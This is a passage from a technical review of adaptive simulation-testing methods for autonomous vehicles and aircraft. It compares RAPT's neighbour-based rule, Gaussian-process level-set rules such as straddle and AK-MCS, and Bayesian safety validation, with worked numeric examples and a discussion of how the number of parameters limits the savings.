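where n is the number of neighbours. Five neighbours form 5² − 5 = 20 ordered pairs. If three succeeded and two failed, each success differs from two failures and each failure from three successes, which makes 12 differing pairs, so u = 12/20 = 0.6. With an average distance of 0.1 and g = v = 1, the candidate scores 0.06.

The table compares this candidate with three others:

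| Results of the five neighbours | Unalikeability | Average distance | M with g = 1, v = 1 | M with g = 2, v = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 successes, 2 failures | 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.060 | 0.036 |
| 3 successes, 2 failures | 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.012 | 0.007 |
| 4 successes, 1 failure | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.080 | 0.032 |
| 5 successes | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

With equal exponents, the candidate with only one failure nearby ranks first because its surroundings are emptier. With g = 2, the candidate with the more evenly split neighbourhood ranks above it. The second row has the same split as the first but a much lower score because earlier batches already covered that stretch of boundary. The search therefore moves along a boundary as samples fill it in.

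With only two possible outcomes, five neighbours have an unalikeability of at most 0.6. If all four modes occur among them, it is 0.9. The rule therefore tends to place runs where several kinds of behaviour meet, which is often where an engineer would find the outcome hardest to predict.

The last row shows a weakness in multiplying the two factors. When all the neighbours agree, the candidate scores zero, however far away they are. If enough other candidates score above zero to fill the batch, the search will skip that area and any failure region in it. Before the Keyport trials, the team used 30,000 of 150,000 scenarios for a global search and the other 120,000 for the adaptive search. This gives some protection, because the global search can sample an area even when the neighbours agree.

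Mullins later used a sum in place of the product, in a study of ground robots that have to right themselves after tipping over. There the rule is

I = ασ + βV,

where σ is the variance of the neighbours' scores, V is the distance to the farthest of them, and α and β are weights. An empty area now scores well even if all its neighbours agree. The robot search also has its own stopping test. It drops a candidate from an area of agreement once the neighbours are within a coarse distance limit, and a candidate from an area of disagreement once they are within a finer one. When no candidates remain, the search ends, even if some of its budget is unspent.

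This lets a tester specify a resolution instead of guessing how many runs will be enough. But in the 18-parameter mission, halving the typical distance between evenly spread runs would take about 262,000 times as many runs, so the budget would almost certainly run out first.

### Why the team switched to neighbours

The main reason was computing time. Fitting a Gaussian process to n runs takes time proportional to n³, while the neighbour search takes time proportional to kn log n. Going from 1,000 runs to 10,000 therefore multiplies the time by 1,000 for the Gaussian process and by about 13 for the neighbour search. Because the program refits its surrogate from scratch after every batch, doubling the number of runs in a whole search at the same batch size multiplies the total time by 16 with a Gaussian process and by a little over 4 with neighbours.

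Mullins timed both methods on artificial test functions. For 1,000 runs on a function with two inputs, the search took 3.0 seconds with the Gaussian process and 0.6 seconds with neighbours. For 3,000 runs on a function with three inputs, it took 32.7 and 2.1 seconds, respectively. These times are all short, but the underwater study used a million runs. For that many, the Gaussian process's full covariance table would have a trillion entries and take up about eight terabytes.

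The switch did little harm in this case because RAPT doesn't need the surrogate model after the search. Many earlier adaptive methods are designed to produce an accurate surrogate, so they choose runs that reduce its error across the whole space. One of them, LOLA-Voronoi, looks for steep slopes and gaps between runs, much like RAPT's rule. It finds the gaps by dividing the space into cells around each run, and with eighteen parameters the computation can grow roughly as the ninth power of the number of runs. RAPT's result, by contrast, is a collection of finished simulations. Both scenarios in a boundary pair have been simulated, so a poor surrogate can't put a false result on the map, though it wastes simulations and may miss boundaries.

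How accurate the surrogate should be depends on how long each simulation takes. The underwater simulator ran faster than real time, and Mullins reasoned that time spent fitting a model was time the cluster could have spent running more simulations. If a single run takes several hours, a better model is more worthwhile, because the tester has time for only a few runs, each choice matters more, and the computer can fit the model while a simulation runs. Mullins strongly recommends that later work investigate more accurate surrogates, including neural networks. The neighbour rule is therefore a good choice for running many fast simulations. Mullins and colleagues still called it the best-performing version of their search in 2019, but they were using the same kind of simulator.

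### Shrinking the parameters that matter less

Both rules depend on the distance between scenarios, and parameters that have no effect distort it. Suppose two scenarios differ only slightly in the timing of the transmission window, but a small obstacle is in a very different place in each. If the obstacle has no influence on the mission, the two scenarios are practically the same test. The basic neighbour rule still counts them as far apart, so RAPT may run a simulation in the space between them.

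The scaled version, S-NDV, estimates how much each parameter matters and shrinks the scales of the unimportant ones before finding neighbours. Mullins gets these estimates from a classification tree, which sorts runs using a series of questions such as "Did the window last less than 40 minutes?" At each step, the fitting algorithm picks the question that best separates the outcomes. A parameter is important if questions about it account for much of the separation.

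The program then multiplies each parameter, already rescaled to run from 0 to 1, by its importance. For example, let the window have an importance of 1 and the obstacle's position an importance of 0.1, and compare two earlier runs with a candidate:

| Difference from the candidate | Ordinary distance | Scaled distance |
|---|---|---|
| Window 0.05, obstacle 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| Window 0.20, obstacle 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

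The second run is nearer by the ordinary distance measure, but after scaling the first is much nearer, as it should be if the obstacle hardly matters.

With several scores, the program fits a separate tree for each one, because the parameters that decide whether the vehicle finishes its mission may differ from those that decide whether it gets home. It applies the neighbour rule once with each set of importances and averages the results:

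M = (1/m) × [M₁ + M₂ + … + Mₘ],

where m is the number of scores. A candidate on the boundary of one score therefore gets only half as much credit when there are two scores, if the second is the same all around it, and a quarter as much when there are four. This averaging is one reason why the search weakens as the tester adds scores.

Fitting the trees adds some work but doesn't change how fast the total work grows. The benefit can be large, as the test with up to ten useless parameters showed. Mullins also considered removing useless parameters from the search, which might have helped further.

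Shrinking a parameter is safer than dropping it, because the random candidates still cover its whole range. But a parameter that matters only in a small part of the testing space may still get very little importance. Scenarios that differ only in that parameter then count as near-duplicates, so the distance factor makes the search less likely to try more of them, and it may never run the simulations that would correct the importance estimate. This risk is greater in the first few batches, when the tree has few runs to learn from.

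RAPT uses the same importances to match scenarios across a boundary, so the scaling also affects which pairs an engineer sees at the end. In the pairs that Mullins shows from the 18-parameter mission, the start times and the order of the mission areas are nearly the same, but the minor obstacles may be in quite different places. The engineer has to trust that those differences had no effect, but could check this by rerunning one scenario with the minor obstacles moved to their positions in the other.

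### No objective function, but plenty of settings

Ordinary optimisation needs an objective function, a formula that rates how bad a run was with a single number. Writing one for the underwater mission would mean deciding how many metres of clearance are worth a missed waypoint, or whether running out of battery is worse than entering a no-go area. These decisions would affect which simulations the search chose to run.

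RAPT avoids those decisions because its rule depends only on whether neighbouring runs differ. It uses the fact that one run ended in total success and the next in safety success only, but not which outcome is better or by how much. Testers can therefore use the same formula for an underwater vehicle, an aircraft or a robot arm. Mullins calls the algorithms "objective-less", although RAPT does maximise an objective, M, which it calculates from the tester's scores with this same formula.

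This works only if the tester has chosen the scores and any thresholds well. Continuous scores avoid thresholds during the search, but RAPT rescales each score to run from 0 to 1, so one extreme result can compress the others into a narrow range. If a single vehicle strays three kilometres from an obstacle, all clearances below 30 metres fall within the bottom 1 per cent of the scale, and near misses get almost identical scores.

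A weighted sum of scores, like the one Stankiewicz used for surface vessels, reintroduces a hand-made objective, because the weights influence where the search goes. If the tester cares about whether a continuous score passes a threshold, a rule built around that threshold may work better.

Besides the parameters, ranges and scores, the user must choose the number of runs, the batch size, the number of candidates, the number of neighbours k, and the exponents g and v. With five neighbours, a candidate scores above zero only if its five nearest runs don't all have the same outcome. With fifty, a single failure among 49 successes is enough, although the unalikeability is then only 0.04. A larger k lets the search detect boundaries from farther away, but it blurs their position and can blend two boundaries that lie close together.

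### A joint model for a swarm of drones

Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2025) returned to the Gaussian process in *A Multi-Output Gaussian Process Regression with Negative Transfer Mitigation*, using it to look for boundary scenarios in missions flown by groups of drones. They keep the rule that multiplies gradient by uncertainty, but replace the surrogate with one that predicts several scores at once. If two scores tend to rise and fall together, a run that improves the prediction of one should also improve the prediction of the other.

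For two scores, their joint model uses the covariance table

K = A ⊗ Kₓ.

Here Kₓ describes how similar the scenarios are, as in an ordinary Gaussian process, and A is a two-by-two table of how the scores are related. The symbol ⊗ means that each entry of A multiplies a full copy of Kₓ. The entry a₁₂ is positive if the scores tend to move in the same direction and negative if they tend to move in opposite directions.

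The model has to estimate a₁₂ from the runs, and the estimate can be wrong. If the first score gives a strong, clean signal and the second a weak, noisy one, the first dominates the fitting. The algorithm may then settle on a negative a₁₂ even though the scores rise together, so that each score pushes the prediction of the other in the wrong direction. This is called negative transfer. In an adaptive search, it also leads the algorithm to run simulations where the model predicts a slope that doesn't exist.

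Jiang and colleagues try to prevent this by adding a penalty to the quantity that the fitting algorithm minimises:

loss = −log(likelihood) + Σ wⱼ(θⱼ₁ − θⱼ₂)².

The likelihood measures how well the model explains the runs. Each pair θⱼ₁ and θⱼ₂ holds the same kind of setting for the two scores, such as their noise levels, and the penalty pulls the two values together. Because the scores can have different amounts of noise, the penalty is temporary. It starts after the fit has begun to settle, at around 30 iterations in the paper's example, and the algorithm then reduces the weights wⱼ almost to zero one after another. This is meant to nudge the fit out of a poor solution and then let the settings separate again.

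The results on artificial functions were mixed. With one input, the new model had a lower prediction error on unseen data than the conventional joint model for all nine outputs, by about 7 per cent on average. With three inputs, its error was lower for seven of the nine outputs and 8 and 13 per cent higher for the other two. In each of the three-input tests, a separate Gaussian process predicted the first output better than the new model did. So the penalty often helps, but it doesn't bring the improvement "across all outputs" claimed in the paper's abstract.

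For the drone test, Jiang and colleagues simulated a group of drones searching an area with obstacles, varying two parameters and recording two scores. They ran the adaptive search once with the conventional joint model and once with the new one, changing g and v during each search. At first, the adaptive search chose uncertain scenarios to improve the model. From the 80th iteration, when new runs were hardly changing the predictions, it concentrated on the steep areas. A clustering algorithm then sorted the results into four performance modes, discarded isolated runs, and paired neighbours from different modes.

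| | Conventional joint model | New joint model |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 320 | 409 |
| Runs discarded as isolated | 44 | 104 |
| Runs kept | 276 | 305 |
| Boundary pairs | 321 | 319 |

The new model produced two fewer pairs from 89 more runs, so the study provides no evidence that it finds more of them. But the number of pairs is a poor measure of a map's quality. A hundred runs crowded around one short stretch of boundary can produce as many pairs as a hundred spread along its whole length, and the second set is much more useful to a tester. Jiang and colleagues base their case on this difference, reporting that the new model's pairs were closer together and more evenly spread, and that the conventional search left one part of the testing space with no runs.

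Their plots support the point about spread, but the paper doesn't report the average distance between pairs or how much of the boundary each search covered. The searches also had different numbers of runs. Jiang and colleagues argue that stopping earlier or later would change the number of runs but not their arrangement. However, 28 per cent more runs could fill in some gaps whichever model chose them. With only one search per model, the difference could also be due to luck. A better test would repeat the searches with the same number of runs on a system whose boundaries are already known.

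The drone test included neither separate Gaussian processes for the two scores nor RAPT's neighbour rule, so it does not show whether a joint model is worth the trouble. The test was also too small to have the problem that made the RAPT team switch. Its 409 runs and two scores produce a joint covariance table with 818 rows, which an ordinary computer can handle in moments.

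## How do methods built around a pass-fail threshold choose the next run?

A tester who already knows what counts as failure can ignore many of the changes that RAPT's rules are designed to find. Suppose a vehicle fails whenever it comes within 50 metres of an obstacle. Shifting the obstacle slightly might cut the vehicle's closest distance from 300 metres to 120, which is a steep change, but the vehicle passes both times. This tester needs runs in which the closest distance is near 50 metres.

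Statisticians call the problem level-set estimation. Given a continuous score f(x) and a threshold h, the search sorts every scenario x into one of two sets, those with f(x) ≥ h and those with f(x) < h. Only the sign of f(x) − h matters. Suppose the score is a distance and the threshold is 50 metres. A surrogate model can be wrong by 100 metres about a scenario whose true distance is 300 metres and still classify it correctly, but an error of 2 metres can misclassify a scenario whose true distance is 51 metres.

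Most of these methods use a Gaussian process as the surrogate, which gives each untried scenario a predicted mean μ and standard deviation σ. The selection rules differ in how they combine μ and σ with the threshold h.

### The straddle rule and AK-MCS

Bryan, Schneider and colleagues (2005), in *Active Learning For Identifying Function Threshold Boundaries*, wanted to know which combinations of seven cosmological parameters fit measurements of the cosmic microwave background. They proposed the straddle rule, which simulates the candidate with the highest value of

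straddle = 1.96σ − |μ − h|.

The first term raises the straddle value where the model is uncertain, and the second lowers it as the prediction moves away from the threshold. If the model's uncertainty is accurate, the true score has a 95 per cent chance of lying within 1.96σ of the prediction. The straddle value is positive when that interval contains h.

Structural engineers developed a similar method to estimate how often a structure will fail when its loads and materials vary. Echard, Gayton and Lemaire (2011), in *AK-MCS*, combined active learning, kriging (an older name for Gaussian-process prediction) and Monte Carlo simulation. Their program first draws a large population of scenarios at random, in proportion to how likely each is in service. It simulates a few of them, fits the surrogate, and then repeatedly simulates the member of the population with the lowest value of

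U = |μ − h| / σ.

U is the number of standard deviations between the model's prediction and the threshold. This general form comes from the software documentation *Principle of AK methods*; Echard and colleagues used a threshold of zero. *Sequential design of computer experiments* (Bect, Ginsbourger and colleagues, 2010) shows that the probability that the model has put a scenario on the wrong side of the threshold is 1 − Φ(U), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. AK-MCS simulates the scenario with the smallest U, which is therefore the one the model is most likely to have misclassified.

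The two rules can disagree. With h = 50, consider three candidates:

| Candidate | Mean μ | Standard deviation σ | Straddle (highest wins) | U (lowest wins) | Chance of misclassification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 5 | −0.2 | 2.00 | 2.3% |
| B | 52 | 3 | 3.88 | 0.67 | 25% |
| C | 80 | 20 | 9.2 | 1.50 | 6.7% |

The straddle rule picks C. Its predicted distance is a comfortable 80 metres, but the model has so little data there that the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 41 to 119. A run at C could reveal a new failure region or show that a large area is probably safe. AK-MCS picks B, which lies almost on the threshold in an area that earlier runs have covered well, so a run there would more precisely locate a boundary the tester already knows about.

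With a multiplier below about 1.65 instead of 1.96, the straddle rule would also pick B. AK-MCS would pick C if C's standard deviation were more than 45 metres.

### Getting stuck in one place

Bryan and colleagues also tried choosing the candidate with the highest chance of misclassification, which ranks candidates in the same order as U. They tested this and other rules on artificial functions, counting the runs each needed before the surrogate put 99 per cent of test points on the correct side (95 per cent for the function with four inputs):

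| Selection rule | Smooth function, 2 inputs | Function with jumps, 2 inputs | Smooth function, 4 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 617 | 7,727 | 6,254 |
| Highest chance of misclassification | Over 10,000 | Over 10,000 | 6,121 |
| Highest variance | 207 | 4,306 | 2,320 |
| Chance of misclassification × σ | 113 | 740 | 1,362 |
| Straddle | 106 | 963 | 1,265 |

Choosing runs by the chance of misclassification alone did worse than choosing at random on both two-input functions and about the same on the third function. Once the search had found one point on the boundary, it kept choosing others close by, where the chance of misclassification was still near one half. Multiplying that chance by σ fixed this, because σ is small near earlier runs. RAPT's rules multiply by an uncertainty or distance term for the same reason.

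AK-MCS is partly protected against sampling repeatedly in one place because its population of scenarios is fixed. Each scenario drops out once the program has simulated it, so the program eventually runs out of doubtful scenarios in any one place. Bryan and colleagues drew new random candidates before every run, so another one was always likely to be near the same spot.

But a fixed population can also leave out the failures. If one scenario in a million fails, a population of 100,000 probably contains no failures for the rule to select. *Active learning for structural reliability* (Moustapha, Marelli and Sudret, 2021) found that most later methods modify AK-MCS or one other early method. It compared 39 combinations of surrogate, probability estimator, selection rule and stopping rule on 20 problems. The results favoured pairing the surrogate with more sophisticated estimators, which, unlike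 plain random sampling, can concentrate on rare failures.

The number of candidates seems to have only a modest effect. When Bryan and colleagues cut it from 1,000 to 31 on the smooth two-input function, the straddle rule needed 123 runs instead of 106. This is mildly reassuring for RAPT, which also chooses from random candidates, although two inputs are far fewer than RAPT's eighteen.

### Deciding which scenarios are settled

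The straddle rule picks the next run but doesn't specify when the tester can treat a scenario as classified. *Active Learning for Level Set Estimation* (Gotovos, Casati and colleagues, 2013) added a criterion for this. One of its applications was monitoring algae in a lake, where each measurement takes time and battery power.

Their program starts with a finite list of candidates and gives each one a confidence band, μ ± √β × σ. After every measurement it computes a new band and keeps only the part that overlaps with the earlier ones, so a band can shrink but never grow. If a whole band lies above h, give or take a small tolerance ε, the program files the candidate as above the threshold and doesn't return to it. It treats bands below h in the same way. The next measurement goes to the unclassified candidate with the greatest ambiguity,

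a(x) = min(top of band − h, h − bottom of band).

With √β = 1.96, A's band runs from 50.2 to 69.8, so A counts as settled. B's band extends 3.88 metres below the threshold and C's extends 9.2 metres, which are also their straddle values. Gotovos and colleagues point out that the two rules are identical when √β is 1.96 and the program doesn't combine bands from different steps.

They also proved a guarantee for their method. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classification is correct to within ε, provided the score behaves like a random draw from the Gaussian process that the tester assumed. The band has to be much wider for this. At step t, with |D| candidates on the list,

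β = 2 log(|D|π²t² / 6δ).

For 10,000 candidates and δ = 0.05, √β is about 5.0 at the first step and 6.6 at the hundredth. A band of five standard deviations around A runs from 35 to 85, so A can no longer be classified, and the search needs many more runs before it can classify many candidates. The proviso is also demanding for autonomous vehicles, because a Gaussian process with the usual smooth covariance function does not describe a score that jumps when the software switches to a different route.

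*Active Learning for Level Set Estimation Using Randomized Straddle Algorithms* (2024) classifies scenarios more simply, by which side of the threshold their predicted mean falls on. This gives the tester a complete map at any stage, but the map shows both A and B as passes, even though the model gives B a one-in-four chance of being a failure. A tester about to risk a real vehicle would be better off with a map that marks B as undecided. Other work, such as *An (ε,δ)-accurate level set estimation with a stopping criterion* (2025), addresses when to stop the search.

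### Looking ahead to the effect of a run

The rules above score a candidate using only the prediction at that scenario, but a run also improves the predictions around it. Suppose B lies in a well-sampled corner and a run there would settle the classification of 1 per cent of the testing space, while a run at C would settle 10 per cent. If the chance of misclassification throughout each area is the same as at the candidate, the misclassified scenarios around B make up about 0.25 per cent of the testing space and those around C about 0.67 per cent. The run at C would then remove more error, even though the classification at C is less doubtful than at B.

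Bect and colleagues turn this idea into a selection rule. They choose the x that minimises

J(x) = E[ ∫ τ(y) p(y) dy ],

where τ(y) is the chance of misclassifying scenario y after a run at x, and p(y) is how likely y is in service. The integral is the misclassified share of the testing space, weighted by p. If every scenario is equally likely, it is simply the misclassified volume.

The result of a run isn't known in advance, so the program averages over possible results. For each candidate, it takes a dozen representative values from the predicted distribution and updates the surrogate as if each had occurred. After each update, it adds up the remaining chance of misclassification over a large sample of scenarios, then averages the dozen totals. With 1,000 candidates and the same 1,000 scenarios as the sample, choosing one run takes 12 million evaluations. Bect and colleagues found that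 they could restrict both the candidates and the sample to the few hundred most doubtful scenarios with almost no loss. With 200 scenarios, the number drops to 480,000.

The calculation covers only one run ahead. An optimal plan would have to allow for every possible result of every later run, which is too much to compute for more than a few runs.

Another look-ahead rule, from Zanette, Zhang and Kochenderfer (2018), maximises the expected volume of the region that the model can identify as above the threshold. This suits a tester who wants to certify as large a safe region as possible. Bogunovic, Scarlett and colleagues (2016), in *Truncated Variance Reduction*, reduce the total uncertainty among unclassified scenarios, and can allow for some runs needing more resources than others. *Evaluating Gaussian Process Metamodels and Sequential Designs for Noisy Level Set Estimation* (2018) extends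 look-ahead rules to simulators with random results, and tests them with one to six inputs.

Like a more accurate surrogate, the extra computation is worthwhile mainly when simulations are slow. Bryan and colleagues spent 20 seconds choosing each run of a cosmology program that took about three minutes.

### When the only result is pass or fail

Some scores have no distance to a threshold, because the vehicle either completed its mission or didn't. In that case the surrogate can be a classifier, which predicts the probability of failure. Gaussian process classification assumes a hidden continuous function g(x) and converts it into a probability with the logistic function,

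P(fail) = 1 / (1 + e^(−g(x))).

The predicted boundary lies where this probability is one half.

Batsch, Daneshkhah and colleagues (2019), in *Performance Boundary Identification for the Evaluation of Automated Vehicles*, applied this to a simulated car approaching the end of a traffic jam on a tight left-hand bend. The car braked when its radar detected the slower vehicle ahead. They took the idea of a performance boundary from the RAPT team. They varied three parameters: the car's speed (40–70 km/h), the other vehicle's speed (5–20 km/h) and the width of the radar's field of view (10–25 degrees). They scored each run only on whether the car collided.

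With 100 scenarios, they could already draw a clear boundary. Two of the simulated scenarios on opposite sides of it were:

| Car's speed | Other vehicle's speed | Radar's field of view | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47.27 km/h | 15.76 km/h | 11.36° | Collision |
| 46.97 km/h | 15.30 km/h | 13.33° | No collision |

The speeds are almost the same, so the field of view probably made the difference. A narrow beam points straight ahead and may not detect a vehicle round the bend until it is too late to brake.

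The boundary's location was less certain than it looks in the picture. Batsch and colleagues fitted one classifier to 100 random scenarios and another to 100 evenly spread ones, and the two boundaries were up to 4.5 units apart, counting one km/h or one degree as a unit. The two scenarios in the table are only about 2 units apart. With 1,000 scenarios in each set, the greatest gap fell to 1.25 units. The accuracy test for the small sets was also weak because it used only ten scenarios from each. One classifier got all ten right and the other got nine, but a classifier that misclassified a quarter of all scenarios would still get all ten right about one time in 18.

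Batsch and colleagues left adaptive scenario selection for later work, so their study shows that a classifier can represent a performance boundary but not that it can guide a search to one. They also criticise nearest-neighbour classifiers as unreliable close to a boundary. That matters less for RAPT, which uses its neighbour rule only to decide what to simulate.

Classifiers can use look-ahead rules too, although updating the model for an imagined result is harder when results are only yes or no. Letham, Guan and colleagues (2022) developed rules for yes-or-no results in *Look-Ahead Acquisition Functions for Bernoulli Level Set Estimation*. They applied them to experiments on human perception, in which a person reports whether they noticed something.

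A tester who has a choice should usually keep the continuous score. Clearances of 300 metres and 55 metres are both passes, but the second may be close to a failure. Bryan and colleagues made a similar choice in their cosmology study. They modelled the size of the error for each combination of parameters rather than the confidence level, which was zero for nearly all combinations and so didn't distinguish a poor fit from a terrible one. The size of the error showed in which direction the fit improved, so it could guide the search.

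*Efficient regime boundary detection in discontinuous simulation models* (2026) notes that level-set methods use a Gaussian process when the score is at least continuous and the level set is well defined. A score that jumps is not continuous, but the sampling rules can still be applied. Suppose the threshold is 50 metres and the closest distance jumps from 80 metres to 10 as an obstacle moves. No scenario has a distance of exactly 50, but the result still changes from pass to fail. A smooth surrogate will predict 50 somewhere in the gap, so the rules still choose runs there. However, the surrogate's uncertainty estimates may be wrong. In Bryan and colleagues' tests, the straddle rule worked on a function that jumps, but it needed nine times as many runs as on the smooth function with two inputs.

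### Bayesian safety validation

A tester may want both a boundary and a probability of failure. Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, designed a search that provides both when each run gives only a pass or a fail. The user supplies p(x), a model of how likely each scenario is in operation. The program fits a Gaussian process to the results and converts it into a predicted probability of failure, f(x). In every round it then makes three runs, each with a different rule:

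| Rule | How it chooses a scenario | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration | Highest σ × p^(1/αt) | Find unknown failure regions |
| Boundary refinement | Highest [f(1 − f) + 0.1σ] × p^(1/αt) | Locate the edges of known regions |
| Failure sampling | Random draw from the predicted failure region, giving more weight to likely scenarios and confident predictions | Improve the estimate where failures are likely |

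The term f(1 − f) is largest, at 0.25, when the model gives failure a probability of one half, and falls to 0.09 when the probability is 0.9. The exponent on p shrinks as the round number t grows (α is a constant). With α = 1, a scenario that is a hundred times less likely than another gets a relative weight of 0.01 in round 1, 0.63 in round 10 and 0.95 in round 100. Exploration and boundary refinement therefore start with conditions that the vehicle will often meet and gradually spread to the whole testing space.

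To estimate the failure probability of a system that always gives the same result for the same scenario, the program lays a fine grid over the testing space and calculates

P(fail) ≈ Σ p(xᵢ) g(xᵢ) / Σ p(xᵢ),

where g is 1 if the surrogate predicts failure and 0 otherwise. This needs no more simulations, but it carries over any mistake in the surrogate. If the search never finds a failure region, that region adds nothing to the estimate.

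Moss and colleagues tested what each rule contributes on an artificial problem with two separate square failure regions, one less likely than the other. Each version of the search had 90 runs, and they repeated it five times:

| Rules used | Share of runs that failed | Error in failure probability | Share of the map correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration only | 4% | 4.4% | 97.95% |
| Boundary refinement only | 41% | 93.7% | 95.98% |
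| Failure sampling only | 71% | 21.7% | 96.04% |
| Exploration and boundary refinement | 19% | 18.5% | 98.01% |
| All three | 30% | 3.6% | 97.77% |

Boundary refinement alone did very badly because it can settle on one failure region and never search for the other. Bryan and colleagues had found much the same problem in 2005. Exploration alone estimated the failure probability nearly as well as all three rules together. The main benefit of combining them was finding about seven times as many failures as exploration alone, including one much more likely to occur in operation.

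Someone who only wants a map could probably drop failure sampling, because it places runs inside regions where the model already predicts failure. Exploration and boundary refinement without it produced the most accurate map in the table, but the differences are too small to rely on after five repetitions.

The practical test was a neural network that finds the runway in images from a camera on an aircraft coming in to land. Moss and colleagues generated the images with the flight simulator X-Plane, varying the approach angle (1 to 7 degrees) and the distance to the runway (0.1 to 4 nautical miles). A run counted as a failure if the network missed the runway. They assumed that approach angles cluster around 3 degrees with a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees, and that detection matters more as the aircraft gets closer.

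In 999 runs, the search found 571 failures in several separate regions. The estimated probability of failure was 0.58 per cent, and this estimate settled after a little over 400 runs. The search found many more failures than that probability would suggest because it targeted them; 999 scenarios drawn at random from p would have contained about six failures.

Nobody knows the network's true failure probability, so the estimate can't be checked against it. The estimate also depends heavily on p, as Moss and colleagues stress. Suppose the network failed only on approaches steeper than 5 degrees. With a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees, about 3 approaches in 100,000 would be that steep. With a standard deviation of 0.75 degrees, nearly 4 in 1,000 would be, or about 120 times as many.

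Two parameters are also very few for a landing. The study left out the aircraft's roll angle, the time of day and the weather, which Moss and colleagues suggest adding. Their 500 × 500 grid has 250,000 points, but the same spacing with six parameters would need more than 10¹⁶, so a study with that many would have to estimate the probability another way. In 2023 the method was already being used to supplement the US Federal Aviation Administration's certification process for an autonomous cargo aircraft. The aviation company Xwing funded the work, and two of its employees were co-authors.

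### Hundreds of parameters

The straddle rule works poorly when a testing space has very many parameters. Almost every scenario is far from every earlier run, so σ is large nearly everywhere and hardly varies. The 1.96σ term then outweighs the distance from the threshold, so all candidates get similar values. Ngo, Phan Trong and colleagues (2026), in *High-dimensional Level Set Estimation with Trust Regions and Double Acquisition Functions*, found that the rule often did little better than random sampling in such spaces, even with a Gaussian process adjusted for many inputs.

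Their method keeps the straddle rule but applies it mainly inside a set of small boxes, called trust regions. It works as follows:

1. The program places the boxes at random and fits a separate Gaussian process to the runs in and just around each one.
2. It moves the centre of each box to the point inside it where the predicted score is closest to h.
3. It enlarges a box, up to a limit, if the range of plausible scores inside is centred near h, and shrinks it if most of the range lies on one side.
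4. When a box becomes too small, the program discards it and uses the straddle rule on the whole space to place a new one.
5. It applies the straddle rule inside all the boxes and simulates the best candidate. Then it returns to step 2.

The boxes are longer in directions where the score changes slowly. This resembles the version of RAPT's neighbour rule that shrinks unimportant parameters.

Ngo and colleagues tested the method on artificial functions and engineering design problems with up to 1,000 inputs. On most of them, it was at least as accurate as the alternatives. On both 1,000-input problems, the ordinary straddle rule found almost none of the points above the threshold. The new method took more than seven hours in total to choose its runs on each of those problems, compared with about eight minutes for straddle, but the extra time matters little if the simulations are slow.

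The method's proven accuracy guarantee covers only scenarios outside the boxes. Because the method deliberately puts the boxes on the boundary, the guarantee excludes the scenarios that matter most for boundary mapping. Ngo and colleagues argue that the boxes take up an insignificant share of the space, which is true by volume. For example, a box that spans half the range of each of eighteen parameters covers one part in 262,144 of the space. The tests measured how many points the method classified correctly, and a method can do well on that without locating the boundary precisely.

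### Known thresholds and unknown modes

RAPT's gradient rule, |∇μ|ᵍ × σᵛ, contains no threshold. The following two candidates show what difference that makes when h = 50 and g = v = 1:

| Candidate | Predicted distance | σ | Gradient | RAPT's gradient rule | Straddle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 200 m | 10 | 400 | 4,000 | −130.4 |
| Q | 52 m | 10 | 20 | 200 | 17.6 |

RAPT picks P and the straddle rule picks Q. At P, the vehicle may be switching from one side of the obstacle to the other. It passes the test either way, so the straddle rule would not search for the switch, but an engineer who wants to understand the software would probably like to see it. At Q, the distance drifts slowly across the 50-metre limit, perhaps with no change in the vehicle's decisions. RAPT would give Q a low priority if it searched on distance, although a safety authority may ask only about the limit. If the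 tester instead gave RAPT a yes-or-no score for keeping 50 metres away, it would search for the crossing at Q but would no longer detect the switch at P.

Several scores are harder to handle with a threshold. If a mission requires at least 50 metres of clearance and 10 per cent of the battery at the end, the tester could run a separate search for each requirement. Alternatively, the tester could search on the smaller of the two margins,

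f(x) = min[(clearance − 50)/50, (battery − 10)/10],

with h = 0. This finds the edge of overall success with one search, but it hides changes from one kind of failure to another, and the divisors 50 and 10 are a judgement about how metres compare with battery charge. RAPT's neighbour rule avoids that judgement when the scores are yes or no. A classifier with more than two classes could also represent several modes, as Batsch and colleagues point out.

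Methods that use a single Gaussian process work best with hundreds or a few thousand runs, while RAPT's neighbour rule can handle a million. A tester with a fast simulator could first use RAPT to find out which kinds of transition exist. If one of them depends on a measurable quantity, such as how close the vehicle comes to a no-go area, the tester could then set a threshold on that quantity and use the straddle rule to locate the transition more precisely.

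## How many runs does adaptive sampling save?

The saving depends mostly on how many parameters affect the outcome. With two or three, an adaptive search can trace a boundary using less than half the runs that an even spread needs. With eighteen, even a perfect search would get only slightly closer to the boundary than an even spread with the same number of runs.

### The largest possible saving

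Suppose every parameter ranges from 0 to 1 and a tester wants runs about ε apart. A grid over the testing space has about 1/ε points along each of its d parameters, so it needs about ε⁻ᵈ runs. A boundary has one dimension fewer than the space it divides, so a tester who already knew where it was and placed every run on it would need only about ε⁻⁽ᵈ⁻¹⁾ runs.

Adaptive sampling therefore reduces the number of runs by a factor of 1/ε, however many parameters there are. With ε = 0.1, the search needs a tenth of the runs. Cutting 1,000 runs to 100 is very useful, but cutting 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁷ is not, because 10¹⁷ runs would still take about 270 million years at a million simulations a day.

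Testers usually have a fixed budget, so they may prefer to ask how fine a map it buys. With N runs, the spacing is about N^(−1/d) on a full grid and N^(−1/(d−1)) on the boundary alone:

| Parameters | Runs for a full grid, ε = 0.1 | Runs for the boundary, ε = 0.1 | Spacing with a million runs, full grid | Spacing with a million runs, boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 10 | 0.001 | 0.000001 |
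| 3 | 1,000 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 6 | 10⁶ | 10⁵ | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| 18 | 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁷ | 0.46 | 0.44 |

With two parameters, a million runs placed on the boundary are a thousand times closer together than a million runs placed on a grid, but with eighteen parameters they are only about 4 per cent closer.

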